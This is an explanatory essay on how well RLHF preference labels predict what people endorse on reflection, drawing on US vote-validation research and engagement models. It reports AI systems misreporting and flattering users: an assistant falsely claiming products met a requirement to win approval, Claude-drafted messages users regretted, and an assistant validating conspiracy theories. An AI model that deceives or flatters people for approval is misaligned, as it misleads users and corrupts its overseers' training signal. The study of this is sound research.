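# How well stated human preferences predict what people endorse, and what this means for AI value learning

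## Preference labels, endorsement and the link between them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human preferences. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train the system to give more answers like the preferred ones. The people who compare the answers are called annotators and are usually paid. The method assumes that the answer someone picks on the spot is a fair guide to what they would endorse later, when they know more. Survey researchers faced a similar question decades earlier, and some of their tools are useful here.

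The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a language model played a shopper who needed a product with 8K resolution and asked an assistant about three options. The assistant, which they had trained on customers' immediate reactions, said that two of the options had 8K resolution, but neither did. This confident answer was likely to look better than an honest one saying that no option qualified, because it gave the shopper something to buy. So the shopper approved of the answer and bought a product, but then found that the resolution was wrong and would not choose that answer again.

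### From a choice to a training signal

The training method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with an annotator who reads a request and two candidate answers, A and B, and picks one. Some interfaces ask for a grade instead. Early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Most of that detail is lost when developers reduce the grade to a binary label, chosen or rejected, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label is also purely relative, so one answer is marked as chosen even if both are wrong.

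Next, the developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. They fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 would make it 88%, and a gap of zero 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. If annotators keep picking B, training raises B's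 score relative to A's until B scores higher.

The last step is optimisation. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, so a systematic error in the labels can spread well beyond the examples that annotators saw. Liang and colleagues describe this danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

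Developers still use this method on a large scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 5 million pairs of votes on AI-generated images, collected through the public Arena leaderboard between April 2025 and June 2026. The researchers first removed careless voters. They also added a score for whether an image contains what the prompt specifies, because the preference model does not explicitly check that.

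In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that AI-generated labels had become the default for language models by 2026. He puts their cost at under a cent each, compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human label, but says leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution and says it also engages crowd workers for "preference selection".

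The reward score r loses much of the information in annotators' preferences. The one-point gap, again, means that A is chosen 73 times in 100, but this could happen in several ways. 73 annotators might prefer A and 27 prefer B. Or only 46 might prefer A, while the other 54 have no opinion, pick at random and split evenly. (Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude.) Or all hundred might lean mildly towards A and each pick it about three times in four. The reward model learns the same gap in every case. Scores also can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because r(A) would have to be larger than itself.

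In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert traces the single number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one. That seems too sweeping for the easy cases. When one answer is plainly better, most people will probably say so both today and next month, and assuming the axioms does no harm. The assumption is a problem for comparisons where people's answers might change.

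### Three things that "preference" can mean

Stated preferences are hard to link to endorsement partly because "endorsement" has more than one meaning. A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer when asked, such as a choice between two answers or a rating. *Behavioural endorsement* is support that a person shows through their actions, such as following advice or coming back to it. *Considered endorsement* is the judgement a person holds after getting the relevant facts and time to think.

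The shopper's statement and behaviour agree, but considered endorsement is missing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar cases among real users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and identified a cluster of roughly 50 instances in which people had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Such cases were very rare, but anyone who checked only whether these users followed the advice would have counted each one as a success.

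People's behaviour can also differ from their stated preferences. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a sensible exercise plan and never open it again. They may well still think, on reflection, that the plan is right, in which case the thumbs-up accurately reflects what they endorse and their behaviour is misleading.

Another example is a student who gives poor ratings to an AI tutor that offers only hints and goes back every evening to one that writes out the solutions. After the exam, the student wishes they had favoured the first tutor. Both the ratings and the behaviour conflict with this considered judgement, and by rating the first tutor poorly, the student rejected something they later endorsed. Errors of this kind are easy to overlook because people rarely regret advice they never took.

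Regret is also an imperfect guide to endorsement. Sharma and colleagues found another cluster of about 50 instances in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated. Some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of them. Most kept believing the theories and expressed no regret. These users' statements, actions and later views were consistent, but they don't amount to considered endorsement because the users never got the relevant facts.

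Economists have long argued over revealed-preference theory, which infers people's preferences from their choices. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choice and preference are different things. Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, which Lambert takes to mean that preferences may not be measurable at all. A smoker who buys a packet every morning but wishes not to want it would illustrate either point. Behaviour therefore cannot simply serve as the standard for judging what people say they prefer, and what could is still disputed.

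### Reliability, validity and three rates

Psychologists and survey researchers distinguish a measure's *reliability*, how consistently it gives the same answer when repeated, from its *validity*, how well it captures what it is meant to capture. If an annotator picks at random between two options, the labels are neither reliable nor valid, because they match the annotator's own earlier labels, or anything else, about half the time.

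The harder problem is that a measure can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the whole RLHF pipeline as a measuring instrument and give the example of the word "helpful". One annotator takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency, so if the developer meant something else, asking the same annotators again will not reveal the mistake.

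Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem outside AI assistants in *From Constitutions to Control*, and call it label bias. An earlier study of American healthcare found that spending on patients, though it can be recorded exactly, diverged systematically from their medical need, and that using it as a proxy for need produced racial disparities in who got medical resources. By analogy, when annotators favour answers that agree with them, adding more equally careful annotators will only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

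Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates about AI-generated labels, that human labels have high noise and low bias while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Roughly, this means that AI judges are more reliable and human annotators are more valid. Reliability is easy to check by asking again. Checking validity requires some knowledge of what the labels should have been, and the shopper's case casts doubt on whether human labels have low bias.

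According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference is stable over time, survives a change of wording, fits with the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person actually chooses. A researcher can test the first three properties by asking more questions, but testing the fourth requires a measurement from outside the questionnaire. An outside measure used to check a stated answer is called a *criterion*.

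Liang and colleagues could define an exact criterion for their simulated shop because they set the customer's requirements themselves, which nobody can do for a real person. A purchase scores −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer required, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 gets 0.75. The stated answer is the customer's satisfaction rating, from 1 to 5, which is checked against this score.

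Once there is a criterion, three rates describe how well a "yes" (a thumbs-up, say, or a choice of that answer over its rival) tracks endorsement:

- how often people who endorse the answer say yes to it, which statisticians call sensitivity;
- how often people who do not endorse it say yes anyway, the false-positive rate;
- what share of the people who say yes endorse it, the positive predictive value.

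A developer who trains on approvals depends most directly on the predictive value, and it behaves less intuitively than the other two. Write s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and p for the share of all users who endorse the answer. Then:

share of yes-sayers who endorse = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users rate a piece of advice that 600 of them would endorse on reflection. Of those 600, 90% (540) approve of it in their ratings, as do 40% (160) of the other 400. The advice therefore gets 700 approvals, 77% of them from people who would endorse it on reflection.

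If the advice gets worse, so that only 200 users would endorse it, but 90% of those users and 40% of the rest still approve, there are 180 + 320 = 500 approvals. Only 36% of these come from endorsers. Endorsement has fallen by two thirds, from 60% of users to 20%, while the approval rate has fallen only from 70% to 50%. The approval rate therefore understates how much worse the advice has become, and a predictive value measured on one kind of question may not hold for another where endorsement is rarer.

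f can also change when a model is trained to collect approvals. The model can gain approvals by giving advice that more people endorse, or by giving advice that is more persuasive to people who would not endorse it. The developer cannot tell from approvals alone which has happened.

### Why compare this with voting

Calculating any of the three rates requires knowing both what people said and what was true of those same people. Preference datasets seldom record both. Most capture short-term preferences, as Sharma and colleagues note, and a label alone doesn't show what the annotator thought a month later.

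Voting is one of the few subjects on which researchers have both people's answers and a record of what they did. After an American election, survey interviewers ask people whether they voted. Voter files list registered voters and the elections in which each of them voted. Researchers can match a respondent to the file and check that person's claim, which is called vote validation. Some people claim a vote when the record shows none, which is called *overreporting*. Each rate has a direct counterpart here: how often voters say they voted, how often non-voters say so, and what share of those who claim a vote cast one. Matching individuals is much more informative than comparing a survey's total turnout with the official total, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total and only person-by-person records show who gives the wrong answers.

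Vote validation, however, checks a report about behaviour, not a judgement such as an endorsement. Whether someone voted is a fact that was settled on election day and does not depend on how an interviewer words the question. A person's endorsement of a piece of advice may depend on which facts they get, who presents them and how long they have to think. The usual way to find out whether they endorse it is to ask, which yields another statement. Even the voter file does not record preference in the ordinary sense, since it shows that a person voted but not for whom.

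The mistakes also differ in kind. A non-voter who claims to have voted has said something untrue, whether from embarrassment or bad memory. The shopper who preferred the confident answer may have reported that preference accurately, in which case the developer made the mistake by treating a first reaction as evidence of a settled judgement.

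## Reported voting checked against official records

To count the non-voters who claim to have voted, researchers have to find each survey respondent in a voter file. Surveys and voter files share no identification number, so researchers match people on details such as names, addresses and birth dates, and sometimes the match fails. Political scientists agree that surveys show far too many voters, but they still dispute how much of the excess comes from false reports and how much from matching errors.

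### Finding one person among 180 million

Most recent validation studies rely on companies that keep their matching methods private. *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records* (Enamorado and Imai, 2020) used open-source software, so other researchers can follow every step. Enamorado and Imai matched two surveys of the 2016 presidential election to a national file of more than 180 million registered voters. The American National Election Studies (ANES) had 4,271 respondents, and the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), an online survey, had 64,600.

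They first split each name into first, middle and last, and each address into house number, street, apartment and zip code, so that both sources had the same format. The ANES draws its sample from a list of home addresses, so it has an address for everyone. CCES respondents type in their own addresses, and about 11% left theirs out.

Checking every ANES respondent against every registered voter would take more than 756 billion comparisons. Enamorado and Imai avoided this by dividing both sources into 102 blocks, by state and sex, and comparing people only within a block. For example, they compared the 225 Californian women in the ANES with 3.1 million voter records. For each pair, the software compares first name, last name, street name, age, house number and zip code. It grades names and ages as the same, similar or different, so a typing error doesn't rule out a match.

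The software then turns these comparisons into a probability that the two records belong to the same person. It estimates how often each detail agrees in true matches and how often it agrees by chance, and combines the ratios using Bayes' rule:

odds of a match = starting odds × ratio for detail 1 × ratio for detail 2 × …

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one pair in a million is a true match. First names agree in 90% of true matches and 1% of other pairs, so agreement multiplies the odds by 90. Agreement on the last name (90% against 0.1%) multiplies them by 900, and agreement on age (90% against 3%) multiplies them by 30. Together, these agreements raise the odds of a true match to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%. If the house number agrees too (80% against 0.5%), the probability rises to 99.7%. If it doesn't, perhaps because the person has moved, the probability falls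 to 33%.

The software keeps the best-scoring record for each respondent. For the 1,100 ANES respondents whose best score was below 0.75, Enamorado and Imai also searched other states and found 51 more matches. As an optional last step, they reviewed the matches by hand and threw out 284 ANES matches, or 8.7%. In 124 of these cases, the software had probably picked a relative with the same name in the same household.

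Some matching errors still remain. A false match gives a respondent someone else's voting history, while a missed match gives them none. Researchers usually treat people they can't find as unregistered and therefore as non-voters, so an honest voter whom the search misses looks like a non-voter who lied. Stricter rules for accepting a match reduce false matches but increase missed ones.

Some counties take many months to report who voted, which is a reason to wait before checking survey answers against the records. But election offices keep deleting people who have died, moved away or stopped voting, so someone who voted in November 2008 may be missing from a copy of the file made in 2010. Catalist, a company that sells voter data to the Democratic Party, unions and left-of-centre groups, collects the files several times a year and keeps the histories of people who have since been deleted.

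### Half of the recorded non-voters

Catalist's database made it possible to check a survey in all fifty states for the first time. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, had the company match respondents in the 2008 CCES to its records. They tested Catalist beforehand by sending it some details of Florida voters and holding back others, including race. The race on the record Catalist returned matched the one they had held back in 99.9% of nearly 11,000 cases, so Catalist had almost always found the right person.

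Of 26,181 CCES respondents, 84.3% said they had voted, but Catalist found a record of a vote for only 68.5%. Almost all recorded voters (99.1%) said they had voted, as did 52.0% of recorded non-voters.

Among 10,000 such respondents, 6,850 have a recorded vote, and 99.1% of them, or 6,788, say they voted. Of the 3,150 without a recorded vote, 52.0%, or 1,638, falsely say they voted. In total, 8,426 respondents, or 84.3%, say they voted. Of these, 6,788 did, so the predictive value of saying "I voted" is 80.6%.

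That figure is fairly high, even though half of the non-voters answer wrongly, because most respondents had voted. If only 30% had voted, the same two error rates would lower the predictive value to 45%.

Ansolabehere and Hersh compared their results with the ANES surveys of the 1980s, when interviewers went to local election offices and looked people up in paper records:

| Election | Said they voted | Recorded as voting | Recorded voters who said they voted | Recorded non-voters who said they voted | Claimed voters with a recorded vote |
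|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (ANES) | 71.5% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 27.4% | 85.1% |
| 1984 (ANES) | 73.7% | 63.8% | 99.8% | 27.7% | 86.4% |
| 1988 (ANES) | 69.5% | 60.1% | 98.8% | 25.3% | 85.5% |
| 2008 (CCES) | 84.3% | 68.5% | 99.1% | 52.0% | 80.6% |

The share of non-voters who say they voted roughly doubles, while the share of voters who say so hardly changes. The 2008 election doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the 2006 CCES also had a high rate of false claims. Ansolabehere and Hersh suggest that online surveys attract people who know more about politics, and that such people are more likely to say they voted when they didn't. If so, the false-positive rate depends on who answers as well as on the question, and researchers can't apply one survey's rate to another.

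### The people who overreport

False claims of voting come more often from people who follow politics closely than from people who pay little attention to it. Among the recorded non-voters in the 2008 survey, each step up a five-step education scale raised the chance of claiming a vote by about 7 percentage points, with other characteristics held constant, and each step up a scale of interest in public affairs raised it by about 15 points. Higher incomes, stronger party loyalty and more frequent church attendance also raised it. The ANES data from the 1980s showed much the same pattern, except that they showed no difference between men and women, whereas in 2008 women were less likely to overreport.

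Enamorado and Imai found that in 2016 education, partisanship and political interest still predicted overreporting, but age and religion were no longer strongly related to it. Black respondents overreported more than others, by a wide margin in the ANES and a small one in the CCES.

This profile distorts research on who votes. Comparing self-described voters with self-described non-voters counts overreporters as voters, which removes the people who most resemble voters from the non-voting group. In the 2008 survey, self-described voters were 22 percentage points more likely to have a bachelor's degree than self-described non-voters, but the gap between recorded voters and recorded non-voters was 10 points. Men also reported voting at a higher rate than women, although the records showed that women had voted at a higher rate.

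This is the label bias that Gaebler and colleagues describe, so a larger sample would not have corrected it. In this case, at least, researchers can detect it by checking survey answers against a voter file.

### Forgetting or wanting to look good

Memory lapses probably don't explain why people misreport voting, because 98% of the post-election interviews in the 2008 CCES took place within two weeks of a presidential election, and it is hard to forget so quickly whether you voted in one. Ansolabehere and Hersh also point out that forgetful voters should sometimes say they had stayed at home, and almost none did. This argument is weaker, because memory can fail in one direction. A person who votes in most elections but missed this one may assume they voted as usual.

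The leading explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Many people consider voting a duty, and those who feel this most strongly have the most reason to hide that they didn't vote. This fits the profile of overreporters as educated, partisan and politically engaged. Offering respondents an acceptable excuse for not voting also reduces false claims of having voted. People seem to feel embarrassed even without an interviewer, since overreporting is also common in mail and online surveys.

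Ansolabehere and Hersh tested this explanation by checking answers that carry less prestige. Among registered Democrats, 94.6% reported their party correctly, as did 93.3% of registered Republicans. In the southern states that record race, 95.1% of Black and 94.3% of white respondents reported the race listed on their record. But 64.2% of people with no registration said they were registered, and being registered is as respectable as voting. The respondents and the matching were the same for all these questions, but large errors appeared only where the wrong answer was flattering.

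Accuracy was lower in a few cases that prestige can't explain. Only 73.9% of people registered as independents or with small parties reported their registration correctly, and 15% of those who had voted at a polling station on election day said they had voted early or by mail. So people also misreport out of ordinary confusion, but this is much rarer than false claims of voting, and different people are prone to it.

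Researchers can compare someone's stated race or party with the record only after finding the record. The high agreement is therefore good evidence that Catalist made few false matches, but it doesn't measure how many real voters the company failed to find.

### The case against the records

The main objection by Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2011), in *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*, concerns missed matches. Krosnick and Lupia had been directing the ANES and wanted to add official records to its data. They contacted 22 companies, but most would not give enough detail for anyone to replicate their matching. The researchers therefore collected the files of six large states themselves and looked for 994 respondents to a 2008 ANES panel, using three sets of rules. The strictest required an identical name, address and birth date, while the loosest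 allowed for nicknames and typing errors and accepted a different address if the birth date was the same.

| | Registered | Voted in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures for comparable adults | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Respondents' own answers | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Loosest matching | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Moderate matching | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| Strictest matching | 45.6% | 39.6% |

The argument rests mainly on the registration figures. Respondents' own answers came within three points of the official rate, while even the loosest matching fell ten points short. In North Carolina, the matching found registrations for 58% of respondents, against an official rate of 93%. Respondents there had more often left out their birth date or given a post office box as their address. North Carolinians are unlikely to lie about registration far more than Californians do, so the matching must have missed many registered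 people.

The loosest matching put turnout at 65.9%, close to the official 63.0%. Berent and colleagues think the figures are close because two errors cancel out. Survey respondents vote more than the public does, and the search misses some of their voting records. A researcher could easily mistake the close match for proof that validation works. Suppose official turnout is 60%, but 80 out of 100 respondents voted and all 80 say so. If the search finds records for only 65 of them, the validated rate looks about right, but 15 people who told the truth appear to have lied.

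The records offer some support for this. Among respondents whom the researchers could match, 88% to 90% had voted according to the files, compared with 72% of all registered voters in those states, so the panel did contain people who were unusually likely to vote. When the researchers found a person's record, it agreed with that person's answer about 93% of the time. The journal version of the argument, *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* (2016), concludes that the apparent accuracy of validated turnout is "likely an illusion".

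This objection also weakens two arguments that Ansolabehere and Hersh use to defend the records. They note that some recorded non-voters claim to have voted, while recorded voters almost never deny it. But failing to match voters to their records would produce the same pattern, because it can only make a true claim of voting look false. They also note that overreporters resemble voters, but if Berent and colleagues are right, the resemblance exists because many of these people did vote.

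### What survives the objection

Part of the reply is about method. Berent and colleagues used a single copy of each state's file from 2010, so they missed people who had voted in 2008 but had since dropped out of the file. Catalist keeps those people, who made up 3% of its matches in the CCES. It also fills in missing birth dates from commercial data, as it did for 17% of matches. Researchers who search the files themselves would therefore miss more voters than Catalist did.

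Ansolabehere and Hersh then tested whether bad records explained their results. They sorted counties by the quality of their voter files and found that overreporters had the same profile in the best quarter as in the worst. If missed matches were the main cause, recent movers should also have been more likely to appear as overreporters, because they are harder to match to their records. But among recorded non-voters, recent movers were slightly less likely to say they had voted.

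Pew Research Center seems to have found the reverse in its data on the 2014 election. Among people who said they voted but had no record of voting, 48% had lived at their address for at least five years, compared with 70% of verified voters. But Pew was comparing these people with voters, and people who move often are less likely to vote. Pew acknowledged that its matching had probably missed some real voters. It still treated the records as correct because it judged overreporting to be the larger error.

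The most useful evidence comes from people whom researchers found in the voter file. If the file shows that someone didn't vote in 2016, a missed match can't explain why they claim to have voted. Enamorado and Imai estimate that 31% to 34% of such people in the ANES claimed to have voted, depending on whether the matches had been reviewed by hand. In the CCES, about 44% did.

This also explains the 93% agreement that Berent and colleagues reported. Their figure combines non-voters with voters, who have no reason to misreport. Depending on the matching rules, only about 10% to 12% of their matched respondents had no recorded vote, and nobody who denied voting had a record of doing so. The 7% or so whose answers disagreed with the record must therefore have been recorded non-voters who claimed to have voted, and they make up more than half of the recorded non-voters. This is a small group,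 roughly a hundred people at most, but it suggests that overreporting was common even in the data that Berent and colleagues used to argue against it.

A weaker version of their objection still holds. Election offices sometimes fail to mark that a person voted, and even rare failures matter when voters greatly outnumber non-voters. In the 2016 ANES, Enamorado and Imai matched 2,436 recorded voters and 378 recorded non-voters, and about 127 of those non-voters said they had voted. If the offices had failed to mark just 2% of votes, about 50 of the 127 would have been telling the truth, and the rate of false claims among real non-voters would be about 24%, not 34%. The 2% is hypothetical but plausible. In 2008, a quarter of CCES respondents lived in counties where the number of votes marked in the voter file differed from the official count by more than 2%.

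Many non-voters do claim to have voted, but the exact share is less certain than a figure like 52.0% suggests. Reviewing matches by hand, for example, lowered validated turnout in the 2016 ANES from 63.6% to 58.1%. The second figure is closer to the official rate of 58.8%, but Berent and colleagues showed that a flawed method can still produce an accurate total.

### Who takes the survey, and what it does to them

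Surveys show too many voters for reasons besides overreporting. Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, separated three causes in the face-to-face part of the 2012 ANES, which put turnout at least 13 points too high. Overreporting accounted for 6 points. Another 4 came from nonresponse, because people who take part in surveys are more likely to vote. The last 3 came from the interviews themselves, which appear to have prompted some people to vote. Those people reported their votes truthfully, but their turnout no longer represented that of people who weren't interviewed.

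Other studies divide the excess differently. In the 2008 CCES, respondents' recorded turnout was about 7 points above the official rate and their claimed turnout was another 16 points above that, so false claims accounted for more than two thirds of the gap. The two parts were closer in size in the ANES surveys of the 1980s, when recorded turnout was 7 to 9 points above the official rate and claimed turnout another 9 to 10 points above that. Enamorado and Imai attribute more than 90% of the bias in 2016 to overreporting. However, they could not measure mobilisation, and they mainly examined nonresponse by people who dropped out between the two waves of interviews.

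Nonresponse can cause large errors even after validation has removed false claims of voting. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) used the Cooperative Election Study, the current name of the CCES. They kept only respondents whose vote appeared in official records and who named one of the two main presidential candidates, which left 22,061 people for 2024, when another data company, TargetSmart, did the matching. After adjusting for age, sex, race, education and region, their model still underestimated the Republican share of the vote by 16 to 18 points on average across congressional districts in both 2020 and 2024.

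These respondents had voted, so overreporting can't be the cause. Republican voters were less likely to be in the sample, and checking that each respondent had voted did not add the people who had not answered. In 2020, Republican voters' odds of being in the sample were about 0.6 times those of Democratic voters, so an evenly split electorate would have looked 37.5% Republican. The bias was fairly stable, and a correction based on the 2020 results worked well for most districts in 2024.

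### What could carry over to feedback on AI

The misreporting rates for voting don't transfer to chatbot ratings, because nobody has a civic duty to approve of a chatbot's answer. But several of the problems behind those rates don't depend on duty, and nonresponse is the clearest example. If people who dislike an assistant stop using it or never rate it, the remaining ratings will look too favourable even if they are all sincere. A developer who asks the same raters a month later whether they still approve can check those ratings, but won't learn anything about the people missing from them.

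AI developers also have to work with incomplete records. A developer might treat a user as having rejected a piece of advice because the logs show no sign that they followed it, but some users will have followed it on another device or away from a computer. Like voters whom the search missed, these users gave an honest answer that appears to be false. It would be wise to report results separately for people whose later behaviour is known, as Enamorado and Imai did for matched non-voters. A high overall agreement rate can also hide systematic errors. If 90% of users endorse an answer and everyone gives it a thumbs-up, ratings and endorsement agree 90% of the time, although the ratings are wrong about every user who does not endorse it.

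Follow-up questions may also change the behavior they measure. Just as being interviewed leads some people to vote, a message asking users whether they took the assistant's advice may remind them to take it. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens with AI feedback, and how often.

The direction of the errors is less likely to carry over to comparisons of AI answers. Voters almost never deny having voted, because only one of the two answers is respectable. Annotators could err in either direction, so developers would have to measure both errors. An annotator might approve of a flattering reply that they would later reject, or reject a blunt one that they would later be glad of, like the student with the tutor that offered only hints.

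Who overreports also depends on the sense that voting is a duty. Educated and politically engaged people overreport because they care about being voters, and there is no reason to assume that educated annotators are worse at judging recipes or computer code. But people could also misreport their preferences when one choice reflects well on them. If asked whether they want an assistant to challenge their political views, or to give them the long article instead of the summary, they may describe the user they would like to be. A choice between two fonts doesn't reflect on them in this way, and is probably closer to the questions about party and race, which people answered accurately.

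## What could serve as the record for a value

There is no official record of what people endorse, so a researcher who wants to validate preference labels must first choose a criterion, and the same label could pass under one criterion and fail under another. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and gives a thumbs-up to the advice to go. The researcher could check whether the person took the new job, or ask them to rate the advice again two years later, when the start-up has succeeded or failed. The researcher could also show the person how often start-ups fail, give them a week to think, and then ask for a new rating. Or the researcher could check whether the advice fits the principles the person claims to live by.

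### What people do next

Later behaviour is the easiest record to obtain, because developers already log much of what users do. Like a voter file, it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. It is the best evidence of what people endorse when acting takes effort and they have had time to change their minds. For example, someone who has followed an exercise plan for six months probably endorses it.

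When people act on impulse, their behaviour is a much worse guide to what they endorse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

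Their model applies this to someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides. It stays interested after each item with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing more from the session, but it can only leave when the impulsive side lets go. An item is worth v on average while the interest lasts, and every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits the platform at all, this gives:

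expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the thoughtful side wanted and the second covers the extra ones. Here is an example with invented numbers, where v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
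| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions grow until the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user's thoughtful side expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user quits. In the logs, engagement would rise steadily and then collapse. This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy.

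Under this model, developers can still learn from behaviour. When p is zero, longer sessions are a reasonable sign of happier users. Some content is both harder to stop using and more valuable, so the user's benefit may rise with engagement before it falls. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones. Someone who thinks an hour of idle scrolling is a pleasure like any other could reject that assumption.

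Developers could give more weight to the decisions people make when they aren't being tempted. In the model, the thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of what a user values than session length is. Return visits can still mislead, as with the student who went back every evening to the tutor that wrote out the solutions.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

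In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. Users read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

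Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed, which suggests that they prefer it. But users in the study rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a very small difference, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about the other side.

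The experiment can't show that the ratings were right and the behaviour was wrong, because the ratings are stated preferences too. Some users may enjoy an angry political tweet more than they like to admit, just as some non-voters claim to have voted.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds. We can't tell from users' clicks or ratings whether they would endorse such a feed on reflection.

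The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the simulated feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person. It also covered only one point in time. In a longer field test reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers surveyed participants every week for two months. One feed they tested gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. It reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform, so the toxic posts probably added little to that enjoyment.

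### Judgement once the outcome is known

The shopper who needed 8K resolution is the best case for asking people again after the outcome, because the shopper can tell from the product whether the advice was good. Several experiments with human raters have used these later judgments as their criterion, which suits any answer that makes a claim later events will prove true or false.

It is less suitable when the outcome depends on luck. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, asked people to choose between two lotteries. A single random draw decides what both of them pay:

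| Chance of this draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 has better odds because it offers a 42% chance of €9, against 38% for Lottery 2. In the last column, though, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. Overall, 38% of the people who choose Lottery 1 would have won more with Lottery 2, so good advice to choose Lottery 1 could look bad that often if a researcher asked them only after the draw.

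In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose Lottery 2. Some of them may have wanted to avoid that regret, which Herweg and colleagues consider a possible rational motive. If so, even the claim that Lottery 1 is the better choice is open to dispute.

The advice to join a start-up could likewise be sound even if the company fails. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by following many people who received similar advice. They can also ask separately whether the person is glad about how things turned out and whether the advice was good given what anyone knew at the time. The second question is the better criterion, although people find it hard to set aside what they have since learned.

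### Judgement after information and deliberation

The most direct way to measure considered endorsement is to inform people, wait and ask them again. The case for this method is strongest when a preference rests on a factual mistake. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. A student who dislikes the hints-only tutor because they think reading solutions is the best way to learn may change their mind after seeing the evidence.

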